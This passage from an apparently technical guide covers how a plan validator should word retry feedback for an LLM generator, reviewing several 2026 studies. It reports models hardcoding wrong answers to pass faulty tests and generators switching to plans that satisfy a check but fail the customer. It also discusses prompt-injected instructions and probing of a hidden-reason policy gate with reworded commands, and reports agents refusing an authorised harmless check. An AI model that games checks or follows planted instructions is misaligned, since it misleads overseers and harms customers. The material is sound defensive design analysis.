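An instruction can't guarantee that the generator leaves the rest of the plan alone. The order system can instead ask for a *patch*, a list of edits that ordinary software applies to the rejected plan. JSON Patch is a standard format for such lists:

```json
[
  {"op": "test",    "path": "/steps/1/id",        "value": "s2"},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/steps/1/args/site", "value": "YORK"}
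]
```

JSON Patch counts list positions from zero, so `/steps/1` is the second step. The `test` line protects against a miscount, because the whole patch fails if the second step isn't `s2`. The validator must then recheck the whole patched plan, because an edit in one field can break a rule elsewhere.

*ContractRL* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to repair faulty tool calls. The model receives the call, the schema, an error code, the path of the faulty field, and a record of earlier attempts. It gets two attempts, and in each it can write a patch of up to two edits or decline to repair the call. Before applying a patch, the software discards edits that are malformed, point to a missing field, or would change a protected one. During training, the model earned a reward when the repaired call had the right effect in a test environment. Retries, long output and changes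 to unrelated fields reduced the reward.

The main comparison gave four methods the same information about each fault. Each method repaired 192 calls in each of five runs:

| Method | Repaired calls with the right result | Tokens written per call | Unrelated changes per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole call | 91.5% | 137.2 | 0.188 |
| Rewrite with constrained decoding | 88.8% | 146.1 | 0.174 |
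| Patch, trained on examples only | 90.8% | 44.9 | 0.049 |
| ContractRL | 93.6% | 34.4 | 0.017 |

The simple patching method got slightly fewer calls right than rewriting did, so the patch format by itself doesn't seem to make repairs more accurate. ContractRL's lead probably comes from its training and its filter. The format does reliably save tokens and prevent stray changes, and a team that uses a hosted model it can't retrain should expect only those two benefits.

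For order 5521, a patch could pass the stock test by changing the order number to that of a smaller order, so the order number should be a protected field that the software refuses to edit. When Hu and colleagues removed the filter on edits, 26 unsafe calls reached the test tools, compared with none when it was on. Raising the limits from two edits and two attempts to four edits and three attempts increased the success rate from 93.1% to 93.6%, but unrelated changes tripled.

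Patching depends heavily on a correct report. In a separate test with 96 calls per condition, the success rate was 93.2% with an accurate report, 77.9% when the path pointed to the wrong field, and 66.9% when the report used an outdated schema. In another test, leaving out the path and giving only the error code lowered the success rate by about eleven points.

These experiments mostly apply to faults like "thirty", where one field is wrong and has one right value. Hu and colleagues damaged correct calls on purpose, so every fault had a known repair. However, the validator finds a shortage at `s2`, but the generator can fix it in several places. For the order system, patches make sense for `malformed_plan` and `unknown_name`, and a complete new plan is safer for `wrong_order` and `precondition_failed`.

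### One fault or all of them

Reporting only the first fault can use up retries, as happened with Verma's hidden length violations. But some later faults exist only because of an earlier one, so reporting every fault is also a problem.

In the original plan for order 5521, `s2` fails, so only 30 units are reserved when the simulation reaches the shipment, and the shipment fails too. If the retry message lists both faults, the generator may move `s2` to YORK and also add a third reservation for the 20 missing units, even though moving `s2` already fixes the shortage.

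The simplest solution is to stop the simulation at the first failed precondition and report nothing after it. A more thorough validator can continue, but has to keep track of what it no longer knows:

1. When a step fails, mark every fact that the step would have changed as unknown.
2. If a later precondition depends on an unknown fact, skip it.
3. If a later precondition depends only on known facts and is false, report it as well.

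After `s2` fails, the free stock at LEEDS and the number of units set aside for the order are unknown, so the validator skips the shipment's stock test. It still tests whether the order is open, because that doesn't depend on stock. If the customer has cancelled order 5521 in the meantime, the validator reports that failure too. If a skipped test would have found a real fault, the validator will find it when it checks the next plan.

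Unknown names don't have this problem, so one message can list them all and report each mistake only once. A long list of errors may also make the model perform worse. Sun and colleagues worry that too many errors will overwhelm the model, and their data-analysis system selects which past errors and plans to show the model.

Calls with more real faults are also harder to repair. Hu and colleagues report that ContractRL repaired 95.1% of calls with one faulty field in a flat structure and 79.5% of calls with several faulty fields. The two groups contained different calls, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

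### Which fault takes precedence

A step can break several rules at once, as many of the calls that LeanGuard blocked did. For example, a plan written for a chat window might contain `issue_refund` without an order number. The generator could supply the number, but staff would still have to approve the refund. If the retry message mentions only the missing number, the generator uses a retry to add it, and the customer waits for a refund that can't be issued through the chat window.

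Where the validator has found several faults, it should therefore act first on the one that makes a retry pointless. For the order system, this gives the following precedence:

1. `not_permitted`
2. `snapshot_unusable`
3. `customer_decision`
4. the four categories that the generator can fix

Rejections for an unusable snapshot are handled before those that require a question to the customer, because new stock may have arrived. Otherwise, the customer might be offered 45 units when the warehouse has just booked in another hundred.

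The validator can't always follow this list. If a plan doesn't parse, the only possible verdict is `malformed_plan`. If it parses and only an argument is wrong, the validator can look up the action's permission before writing the message. This is a small exception to the rule that a syntactic fault ends the check, and it is worth making for actions such as refunds.

### When the generator sends the same plan again

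Whether a retry can repeat the same steps depends on the fault. If the validator rejects "thirty" and the generator returns the same steps with the number 30, it has followed the retry message exactly. If the plan was rejected for a shortage at LEEDS and the generator returns the same two reservations there, the plan will fail again.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote this distinction into the prompt of a *critic*, a model call that approves or rejects each action before an agent takes it. The critic had to approve a repeated action if the earlier attempt had failed because of a syntax error that the agent had since corrected. It could reject a repeated action only if the earlier attempt had failed for a reason such as an unmet precondition.

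The study doesn't show that the instruction works. Overall, the agent did no better with the critic than without it. Failed preconditions ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. With the critic, the agent also ran out of calls in 15.0% of those runs, compared with 0.6% without it, because every rejected proposal used up a call. Since a failed precondition ended the run, the agent could never repeat an action that had failed in this way.

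The order system can apply the same distinction without a model. It compares the new plan with the rejected one and looks at the category and the revision:

- After `malformed_plan`, it checks the corrected plan in the usual way.
- After `precondition_failed` at the same revision, it rejects an identical plan at once, because the result can't change.
- After `precondition_failed` at an older revision, it runs the simulation again, since a delivery may have made the plan valid.

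Rejecting a plan without giving a reason may lead the model to repeat its mistake. In the bomb-defusal game that Parekh and colleagues used, one model sees the bomb, another has the manual, and each wrong move earns a strike. The models received at least one strike in 56% of single-puzzle games when the clock was paused while they wrote. The most common event after a strike was another strike. Parekh and colleagues couldn't determine whether the models kept reasoning from the same mistaken belief or failed to treat the strike as a meaningful signal. A strike gives no reason for the failure, so a retry message that includes one offers more help than the game does.

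The generator should also have a short record of its earlier attempts. Without one, ContractRL's success rate fell from 93.8% to 91.6%. For the order system, the record needs only one line per attempt, with the category, step and revision. It doesn't need the old stock figures.

### Order 5521, from rejection to accepted plan

For the original plan, the validator fills in its template and sends the generator this message:

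```json
{
  "verdict": "rejected",
  "category": "precondition_failed",
  "step": "s2",
  "path": "/steps/1",
  "observed": "10 units of A17 are free at LEEDS after s1",
  "expected": "at least 20 free units at the site that s2 names",
  "revision": 418,
  "rejected_plan": {
    "steps": [
      {"id": "s1", "action": "reserve_stock",
       "args": {"item": "A17", "site": "LEEDS", "qty": 30}, "after": []},
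      {"id": "s2", "action": "reserve_stock",
       "args": {"item": "A17", "site": "LEEDS", "qty": 20}, "after": ["s1"]},
      {"id": "s3", "action": "create_shipment",
       "args": {"order": 5521}, "after": ["s2"]}
    ]
  },
  "instruction": "Return a complete plan. Keep everything that the correction does not affect."
}
```

The message doesn't mention YORK, but the generator's prompt lists both registered sites. It returns a complete plan in which only the site in `s2` is different:

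```json
{
  "steps": [
    {"id": "s1", "action": "reserve_stock",
     "args": {"item": "A17", "site": "LEEDS", "qty": 30}, "after": []},
    {"id": "s2", "action": "reserve_stock",
     "args": {"item": "A17", "site": "YORK", "qty": 20}, "after": ["s1"]},
    {"id": "s3", "action": "create_shipment",
     "args": {"order": 5521}, "after": ["s2"]}
  ]
}
```

The validator runs both passes on the new plan from the beginning. Snapshot 418 is still current and the plan passes, so the validator records its verdict together with the revision:

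```json
{"verdict": "accepted", "revision": 418, "attempt": 2}
```

The generator could also have kept 10 of the 20 units at LEEDS and added a step to reserve the other 10 at YORK. The validator would have accepted that plan too, because the message stated a condition and left the choice of steps to the generator.

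## Measuring how much detailed feedback helps

The generator corrected its plan for order 5521 after one detailed retry message. This doesn't prove that the message helped, because the generator might also have produced YORK if the order system had only repeated the original request. To measure the value of feedback, an experiment has to compare attempts with feedback to the same number of attempts without it.

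### What extra attempts achieve on their own

The simplest alternative to feedback is *resampling*. The system sends the generator the same prompt again, without mentioning earlier attempts, until the validator accepts a plan or the calls run out. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

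```text
1 - (1 - p)^k
```

Suppose the generator's first plan is valid for 40% of orders. The probability that at least one of four independent attempts is valid is then 1 - 0.6^4, or 87%. If a team added detailed messages and saw its success rate rise from 40% to 87% within four calls, the messages might have contributed nothing.

Published gains don't always separate the effect of detailed feedback from the effect of extra attempts. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that detailed feedback improved a generator of room and poster layouts by up to 66.2%, according to a human evaluator. That figure compares the full loop with the generator alone, so it includes both effects.

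The formula usually overestimates how many orders repeated attempts will solve, because some orders are harder than others. If the generator succeeds 80% of the time on half the orders and never on the other half, its average is still 40%, but four attempts solve only about 50% of the orders. The unsolved half might be orders where it makes the same mistake every time, such as reserving everything at LEEDS because the prompt lists LEEDS first. Feedback can help most on these orders, since asking again without it doesn't work.

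Resampling also needs some randomness. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature zero, the same prompt produces nearly the same reply every time, so asking again achieves little.

### GPT-4 and the early planning studies

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) made an early comparison of feedback levels. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each puzzle from Blocksworld, a standard planning test about stacking blocks, and VAL checked each plan. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 puzzles when it received only a verdict on whether its plan was valid. It solved 43 when it also received the first error, meaning the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, or any unmet goals if every action was possible. It also solved 43 when it received a list of all errors.

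Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the amount of detail had little effect. A gap of six puzzles in 50 could easily be due to chance, but a sample of this size could also miss a useful improvement. GPT-4 did need fewer attempts with more detail, averaging 4.2 when it was given the first error and 5.4 with pass/fail feedback.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) extended the work to 100 problems in each of four tasks and added resampling. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The other two tasks are Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with obscure names for the actions and facts.

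| Share solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Up to 15, pass/fail feedback | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Up to 15, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Up to 15, all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| 15 resampled attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 resampled attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

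Resampling did about as well as detailed feedback in three of the four tasks, especially with 25 attempts. It also used fewer tokens per attempt, because the feedback prompts contained every earlier attempt and grew longer each time. Stechly and colleagues therefore see the model mainly as a source of ideas that the validator then filters.

Blocksworld is an exception to that conclusion, because reporting the first error raised the share of puzzles solved to 87%, well above the share with pass/fail feedback or even 25 resampled attempts. It is also the most similar of the four tasks to the order system, since its error messages identify a step and the fact that made it impossible. If GPT-4 had been equally likely to solve every puzzle, its 40% success rate would have risen to over 99.9% after 15 attempts. It reached only 68%, which suggests that GPT-4 kept failing the same puzzles. The error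 message seems to have helped with some of them.

Listing every error never worked better than reporting only the first. The differences are small, but they support the choice to stop the order system's simulation at the first failed precondition.

Correct verdicts mattered more than detailed feedback. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 55 of 100 Blocksworld puzzles when it checked its own plans and 88 when VAL checked them. As its own checker, GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans.

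### VeriHarness and the list of alternatives

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested which parts of a feedback message help a model repair its plan. They used their program, VeriHarness, to run two open models on 50 games in TextWorld, a generator of text adventures. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, the game ran it from the start, and the model had four calls in total to produce a winning plan.

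In one game, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote the plan "go east", "open chest", "take spork". The second command failed because the chest was already open. VeriHarness could describe this failure in four ways:

- The raw message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" (it counts from zero).
- The second version named the location and the observed value, "open chest", in labelled fields.
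- The third version added *admissible alternatives*, a list of up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point.
- The fourth version gave the same location, observed value and alternatives in ordinary prose.

All retries also included the rejected plan. With the labelled list, Qwen's next plan used one of the alternatives, "take spork from type 4 chest", and won the game.

| Message | Qwen 14B: games won | Llama 8B: games won | Qwen: won on a retry | Llama: won on a retry |
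|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw message | 14 | 8 | 6 of 42 | 2 of 44 |
| Location and observed value | 18 | 9 | 7 of 39 | 1 of 42 |
| With alternatives, labelled fields | 36 | 29 | 27 of 41 | 22 of 43 |
| With alternatives, prose | 35 | 29 | 26 of 41 | 23 of 44 |

The last two columns leave out games that the model won on its first call, before it had any feedback. When the feedback listed alternatives, the models won more than half of the remaining games. When it gave only a location and an observed value, they did no better than with the raw message.

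The second version repeated facts that the model already had, since the raw message gave the number of the failed command and the model could look up the command in its rejected plan. The result therefore doesn't show that the location is useless. Leaving it out altogether might well do harm, as it did in the tests of ContractRL.

The format made almost no difference to the number of games won. Over the 50 games, the labelled version used 17 fewer calls than the prose version with Qwen and 12 fewer with Llama. It also contained a fixed failure label that the prose lacked, so the reduction may not come from the layout. A team can therefore choose labelled fields because its software can process them easily, without expecting them to improve the plans much.

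The list of alternatives showed that the chest was open, gave the exact wording that the game accepts, and in this example contained the winning command. In a two-step quest, a list of 12 permitted commands may often include the one the model needs. In a longer task, the model would have more to work out for itself.

Even here, the list didn't prevent every loss. With the prose version, the number of games that ended on an invalid command fell from 35 to 2 for Qwen and from 41 to 4 for Llama. Qwen still lost 13 other games and Llama 17, presumably because their commands were possible but didn't complete the quest.

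The experiment had no resampling group, but the formula gives a rough comparison. Across the four groups, Qwen won 18.5% of games on its first call and Llama won 13.5%. At those rates, four independent attempts would win at most 56% of games for Qwen and 44% for Llama, and fewer if some games were harder than others. With the messages that included alternatives, the models won at least 70% and 58%, so the messages probably helped more than extra attempts would have.

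### More calls, and faults that the validator misses

Ray and Goyal also varied the number of calls on 15 of the games. Each cell gives the games won with the raw message and then with the labelled alternatives:

| Model | 2 calls | 4 calls | 6 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 5 and 8 | 4 and 11 | 4 and 11 | 4 and 12 |
| Llama 8B | 1 and 5 | 2 and 9 | 2 and 11 | 2 and 11 |

Doubling the calls from four to eight produced no extra wins with the raw message. This may be partly because the models ran at temperature zero, which makes them more likely to get stuck on one idea. Qwen's drop from five wins to four suggests some variation between runs, so a difference of one game means little.

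Results were similar with a small amount of randomness. At temperature 0.3, Qwen played 20 games three times with each type of feedback. It won 5 or 6 games per run with the raw message, 13 or 14 with the prose and 14 to 16 with the labelled alternatives.

No message can help with a fault that the validator doesn't detect. VeriHarness also gave Qwen 15 programming problems from HumanEval, a standard test, with one visible check for each problem and the full set of checks hidden. All 15 first answers passed the visible check, so the model never received feedback. One answer failed a hidden check, so the result was the same 14 correct answers with every version of the message. The single-step refund for order 5521 similarly gets through both of the validator's passes and never triggers a retry.

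For the reservation that fails at LEEDS, a list of alternatives would contain only YORK. The order system's message instead gives a condition, "at least 20 free units at the site that `s2` names", which is a kind of message VeriHarness didn't test. The generator can easily work out the alternative from the condition when only two sites are registered. If there were 200 sites and it had no stock figures, it would have to guess. A list would then save many calls, but it would also reveal which sites have stock.

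### Explaining a denied tool call

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on longer customer-service tasks and compared two responses to a denied call. With a bare denial, the agent learned only that the call had not run. With feedback, it also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm the exchange.

| | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
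| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denials followed by the same call, blocked again | 30% | 22% |
| Denied actions later carried out correctly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The feedback reduced pointless repetition and increased the number of successful corrections (p = 0.02). Its effect on completed tasks is uncertain, because a difference at least this large would appear about 13% of the time if feedback had no effect (p = 0.13).

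Part of the explanation is that many tasks involve no denial. In a separate test of one Qwen model, LeanGuard blocked a call in only 65 of 400 runs. Feedback can't improve runs without a denial, so even a helpful message raises the overall average only slightly.

Many denials also can't be fixed by rewriting the call. The policy rejected 1,613 calls across the two conditions, for reasons that required different remedies:

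| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools instead of the customer's | 534 |
| Complete an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change an argument | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy doesn't allow the action | 153 |

In 344 cases, the right response was to stop trying, so a low recovery rate is partly a sign that the policy was working. These cases are also a reason to route rejections by category, as the order system does, instead of sending every one back to the generator.

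The feedback seems to have produced more corrections without making each one more likely to lead to a completed task. In both conditions, agents completed the task after about three quarters of corrected actions. When they had an action denied and never corrected it, they completed about 35% of tasks in both conditions. This comparison can't show that the corrections caused the success, because agents may find corrections more easily in easier tasks.

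The benefit varied by model. With detailed feedback, Qwen3.5-2B tried each denied action 1.4 times on average instead of 1.9, while the smallest model made five successful corrections in both conditions. The share of completed tasks rose for four of the five models and fell for the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, from 75.9% to 71.2%. The feedback probably didn't cause most of that fall, because 35 of the 43 tasks that this model completed only in the run with bare denials involved no denial in the feedback run. The simulated customers also behaved differently from run to run.

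### Letting software find the correction

A program can sometimes correct a call without using the model. LeanGuard's rules are executable, so Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that tries up to 32 edits in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. The search found a permitted edit for 88 of the 252 denials that needed a different argument (35%), taking a median of 2 milliseconds per denial.

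Two kinds of edit made up 82 of the 88 repairs. In 64 cases, the search changed the refund destination to the original payment method, and in 18 it switched the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card. Both edits choose from a short list of options that an engineer can write in advance. For 47 of the 252 denials, the search had no edits to try.

The agents never received these repairs, because the search ran after the experiment. In 22 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself, and it completed the task in 16 of them, compared with 7 of the other 66 cases. That is encouraging, but the agents that made the correction may have had easier tasks or understood them better.

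In the order system, a similar search could try every registered site for `s2` and find YORK without another model call. As with a patch, the validator would have to recheck the whole plan after each edit. An engineer would also have to decide which edits preserve the customer's intention, because the proof shows only that the rules allow an edit. Even moving the reservation to YORK could be wrong if the customer had asked for everything to come from one site.

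### Two cases in which feedback did harm

*Beyond QASecClaw* (Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B whether a stated condition would always hold in each of 32 Java programs. In half of the runs, the model also received the output of JBMC, a tool that searches for a way to break the condition. This extra information made the model more likely to give an answer, including a wrong one.

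| Average per run | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12.7 | 1 | 18.3 |
| Model with JBMC output | 22.0 | 7 | 3 |
| JBMC and a replay, no model | 26 | 0 | 6 |

The tool's output helped overall, but the share of wrong answers among those the model gave rose from about 7% to 24%. Ordinary software did better with JBMC because it also ran the Java program to see whether the reported failure occurred, and it ignored failures of conditions other than the one being checked. In a larger set of 111 programs, 12 of JBMC's reported failures didn't occur when the program was run, and 8 concerned a different condition. The model saw the raw reports without the results of these runs, so it may have believed some false alarms.

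This experiment applies only partly to the order system, because the model acted as the judge and repaired nothing. In the order system, the validator judges every new plan, so a misleading message can't get a bad plan accepted. It can still waste a retry or lead the generator to break a sound part of the plan, so faults should be confirmed before they are reported. If the stock figure at LEEDS is out of date, for example, a more detailed message about the shortage will only mislead the generator further.

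Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, found a larger harmful effect, but the task was unusual. It used Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust against a contract. Agrawal removed a requirement from each of 12 contracts and asked four models to find a wrong program that the weakened contract would still accept, which would show what the contract had left out.

The models had three calls for each task and made 144 attempts at it under each of these conditions:

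| Condition | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| Three independent calls | 85 (59.0%) |
| Previous program shown, feedback fields left as "not evaluated" | 71 (49.3%) |
| Previous program shown, with real feedback | 39 (27.1%) |

The first independent call alone succeeded in 38 cases, so three calls with real feedback did hardly better than one call without it. The comparison with empty fields helps to explain why. Showing the model its previous program lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points, and adding the real results lowered it by another 22. Malformed answers caused some of the loss, but repairing them automatically still left a gap of 27 points between independent calls and real feedback.

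The likely reason is that the feedback conflicted with the task. The model was supposed to find a wrong program, but the message listed the tests that the program had failed, and correcting those failures removes the errors the task required. The prompt asked for a wrong program and suggested keeping useful failures, but this wasn't enough.

The order system's generator has the opposite job of removing the faults that the validator reports, so Agrawal's main result is no reason to withhold those reports from it. The effect also did not appear in tests with two other languages, Dafny and Lean, where real feedback did slightly better than independent calls.

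The condition with empty fields is more relevant to ordinary retries. It suggests that a model can stick too closely to its previous attempt, which is consistent with pass/fail feedback doing worse than resampling in Blocksworld (60% against 68%). The gaps are modest and the tasks differ, but a feedback message should perhaps contain enough information to offset this tendency.

### Why the results differ

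These experiments disagree less than they appear to, because the messages contained very different kinds of information. The message "This expression equals 12" shows that a solution to Game of 24 is wrong, which the model could have calculated itself, and gives little indication of what to try next. A list of commands that the game accepts provides facts about a world the model can't see and leaves only a few choices. LeanGuard's hints fall between these two, because they often repeat a rule from the agent's instructions but add that it applies now.

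The model must also be able to use the message. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logical structure as Blocksworld but uses obscure names, and GPT-4 received the same kind of error message in both. Compared with pass/fail feedback, reporting the first error raised GPT-4's success rate by 27 percentage points in Blocksworld and lowered it by 2 in Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved so few of the renamed puzzles that a small benefit would have been hard to see, but the difference is still large. A message that `op_17` needs `f_6` may be exact but help the model little.

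The number of attempts also affects how much detailed feedback helps. GPT-4 had 15 chances to find a plan, so luck could account for much of its success, while VeriHarness allowed only four calls. An order desk would rather not make 15 calls for one order, so an informative message is more valuable there than in the planning studies.

Most of the direct comparisons used GPT-4 or open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Agrawal's models were newer and larger, but they were tested on the reversed task. A current leading model will probably get most small orders right on the first attempt and may work out the remaining faults from a short message. Detailed feedback would then improve fewer orders, but it might help more with those that fail, since a stronger model can make more use of the facts it provides. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

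For the order system, the evidence supports sending the failed step and the condition it must meet, and adding alternatives when the generator has no other way to find them. The team can test this on its own rejected plans by comparing four treatments with the same number of calls: resampling, a pass/fail verdict, the condition, and the condition with alternatives. People should judge whether the final plans do what the customers asked, because a count of accepted plans could include a refund for a customer who wanted a shipment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of correct plans from 80% to 90%, the team would need about 200 orders for each treatment, four times as many as Valmeekam and colleagues had.

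## Deciding what to withhold from the generator

The retry message for order 5521 includes the line "10 units of A17 are free at LEEDS after s1". Since `s1` reserves 30 units, a reader can work out that LEEDS had 40 free. This does no harm at an internal order desk, where staff can look up the stock anyway. But in a chat window, the generator may repeat anything in its prompt to the customer, who could be a competitor.

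Detail in an error message often helps the generator correct a plan, so a team needs a good reason to leave it out. The detail might disclose data, show an attacker the policy's limits, help the generator pass a check without doing the task, or carry malicious text back into the prompt.

### Stock levels and other people's orders

Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant to refund order 5522, which belongs to somebody else. If the validator returns "not permitted" for order 5522 but "not found" for an unused number, the customer can tell which orders exist.

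MITRE's *CWE-209*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers error messages that contain sensitive information. It advises programmers to include only what is useful to the intended audience and to avoid inconsistent messages that reveal, for example, whether a user account exists, but it also warns against being too cryptic. This balance is harder to strike in a plan validator because the generator needs the details to write a better plan, but the customer may see whatever the generator has read.

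Withholding a fact from the generator helps only if the generator doesn't already have it. The schema is in its prompt, so a message that `qty` must be a whole number discloses nothing new. Stock figures would be new information, but the team can often protect them without withholding them from the generator. If the generator produces only the plans, and replies to customers come from a fixed template, it can receive stock figures without being able to pass them on to customers.

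If the same model does both jobs, the message can leave out the number of free units: "`s2` needs 20 free units, and fewer are free after `s1`". The generator can still move the reservation to YORK. But if YORK had fewer than 20 units too, the generator would have to guess how to split the order.

### How much four attempts can reveal

The number of possible feedback histories limits how much information a retry loop can disclose. Suppose the loop ends when the validator accepts a plan or after four attempts. If the validator returns only "accepted" or "rejected", there are five possible histories: acceptance on the first, second, third or fourth attempt, or no acceptance at all. The loop can therefore disclose at most log2(5), or about 2.3 bits.

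If each rejection also names one of the seven categories, there are many more histories:

```text
accepted on attempt 1        1
accepted on attempt 2        7
accepted on attempt 3       49
accepted on attempt 4      343
rejected four times      2,401
total                    2,801   (11.5 bits)
```

If the checker also names the faulty step, a three-step plan has 21 possible rejections and 204,205 possible histories, or 17.6 bits. A list of admissible alternatives can reveal far more. With 200 sites, a list of those with at least 20 free units could take 2^200 forms, so one message could carry up to 200 bits.

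The order system reveals less than it would if all 2,801 histories were possible, because it returns only four categories to the generator and rechecks an outdated snapshot without mentioning it. If it also ends the loop with the same neutral reply for the other two categories, 426 possible histories remain (8.7 bits). Many of these reveal nothing confidential. For example, a message about a missing bracket depends only on the plan and the schema.

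Even a few bits can matter, since one is enough to confirm that order 5522 exists. The limit also applies only to a single loop, and a person can open many chats. Six yes-or-no answers can identify one number out of 64, so a patient customer could eventually work out the stock at LEEDS from verdicts alone.

### KAIJU, where a blocked call looks like a broken one

The generator may also be following instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or a web page. A message such as "refunds above 100 pounds need approval" would then help the attacker choose the next request. MITRE notes more generally that attackers can use detailed errors to refine an attack.

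Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a system that hides the reason for a block from the model. The model first writes a plan as a graph of tool calls. Before each call, ordinary program code makes three checks:

1. The tool must be on the list for this task.
2. The call's impact must not exceed the ceiling for the task or for the tool. Reading counts as 0, writing as 1 and deleting as 2. The person or program that starts the task sets its ceiling, and the model can't change it.
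3. An outside service must approve the particular resource, such as a file or a flight zone. If the service doesn't answer, the gate denies the call.

If a task with a ceiling of 1 includes deleting a file, the gate blocks the deletion. The model that reviews progress is told only that the node (one call in the graph) has failed, just as it is when a tool breaks. Guerin and Guerin argue that the model therefore can't probe the policy, and conclude that there is "no adaptive attack surface".

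Their experiments don't test this claim, because none included an attacker and every mode used the same gate. The researchers ran 40 queries in KAIJU's three modes and in a conventional loop where the model sees each result, then compared one mode with the loop on 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They measured speed, completion, answer length and accuracy. Testing the claim would require attacking two versions of the system, one that explains blocked calls and one that doesn't.

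The design also allows some probing. After a failure, KAIJU prompts a model to try other parameters, use a different tool or skip the step. This model can't distinguish a blocked deletion from a network fault, so it may try another way to delete the file, and the result of each attempt shows whether that variant got through. The gate should stop most of these attempts, but it checks general tools such as shell commands partly by matching text patterns, and a reworded command might not match.

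Secrecy is also a weak defence if the policy fails once somebody knows the limit. If refunds above 100 pounds need approval, the rule should count all refunds on the order, so that nobody can avoid approval by splitting a large refund into small ones. An attacker then gains little from knowing the figure. There is a better case for keeping fraud screening rules secret, because a fraudster who knew the warning signs could avoid them.

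### The cost of a generic failure

If broken and forbidden calls produce the same message, the generator has to treat them alike, even though only the broken ones may be worth repeating. In about a fifth of LeanGuard's denials, the right response was to stop. With a generic failure message and a limit of four calls, the generator could make three more useless calls in each of these cases while the customer waits.

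*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a similar fault in its own harness, the software that runs a model and its tools. One part of the harness misreported a refusal as an empty response and prompted the model again.

An explicit denial can also stop a cooperative agent. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. Claude Code agents stopped even when their prompt said the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the server's notice more authority. The task was harmless and nobody was attacking the agents, so a manipulated generator might behave differently. But an agent that sees only a generic failure has no explicit denial to follow.

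Anthropic gives the model less than a full explanation, but doesn't leave it retrying indefinitely. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks risky ones, which redirects Claude to a different approach. If Claude keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a permission prompt. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used this mode by default since 14 August 2026, unless the user had already chosen another, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

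Partial explanations can also mislead people. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines this problem in seven sets of rules for software access and public benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. A model's explanation mentions only the assets, so a family that reduces them and reapplies will be denied again because it still owns the home.

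In six of the seven rule sets, when several reasons for denial applied, fixing just one almost never changed the decision. Arunkumar V had 20 models explain such denials. Among the 17,859 explanations that covered at least one reason in full, 37% didn't mention enough for the applicant to succeed. But for the strongest models, 92% to 99% of explanations cited facts that could change the outcome if the applicant acted on them.

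A refund might lack a manager's approval and also be under fraud review. Telling the generator only about the missing approval discloses one rule, takes up the manager's time and still leads to a second denial. For this refund, a neutral reply that ends the loop is better than a partial explanation.

### Plans that satisfy the check but fail the customer

After the validator rejects several plans for lack of stock, the generator could switch to the single-step refund, which both passes accept. Reporting every fault in detail could make this kind of switch easier, because each message shows the generator what the check will accept.

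Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, studied how models respond when the check is wrong. They took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each, so both tests had wrong answers. After each attempt, the model received one failing test, which could be sound or faulty. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems as the attempts went on.

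Chen and colleagues found that most models rarely cheated outright. In 40% to 70% of these models' faults, the model had misread the task in a way that made the faulty test look right. But after extra training, one Qwen model wrote the wrong answer directly into the program in 435 of 855 faults. Training it on examples with faulty tests cut the total to 85. The new version did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, possibly because it had also become slower to accept correct feedback.

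Withholding detail doesn't fully solve this problem. The models in the experiment were shown at most one failing test at a time and still changed correct programs. If a registry entry wrongly required 200 free units instead of 20, even a brief message might lead the generator to distort a sound plan to meet the requirement, so someone has to correct the entry.

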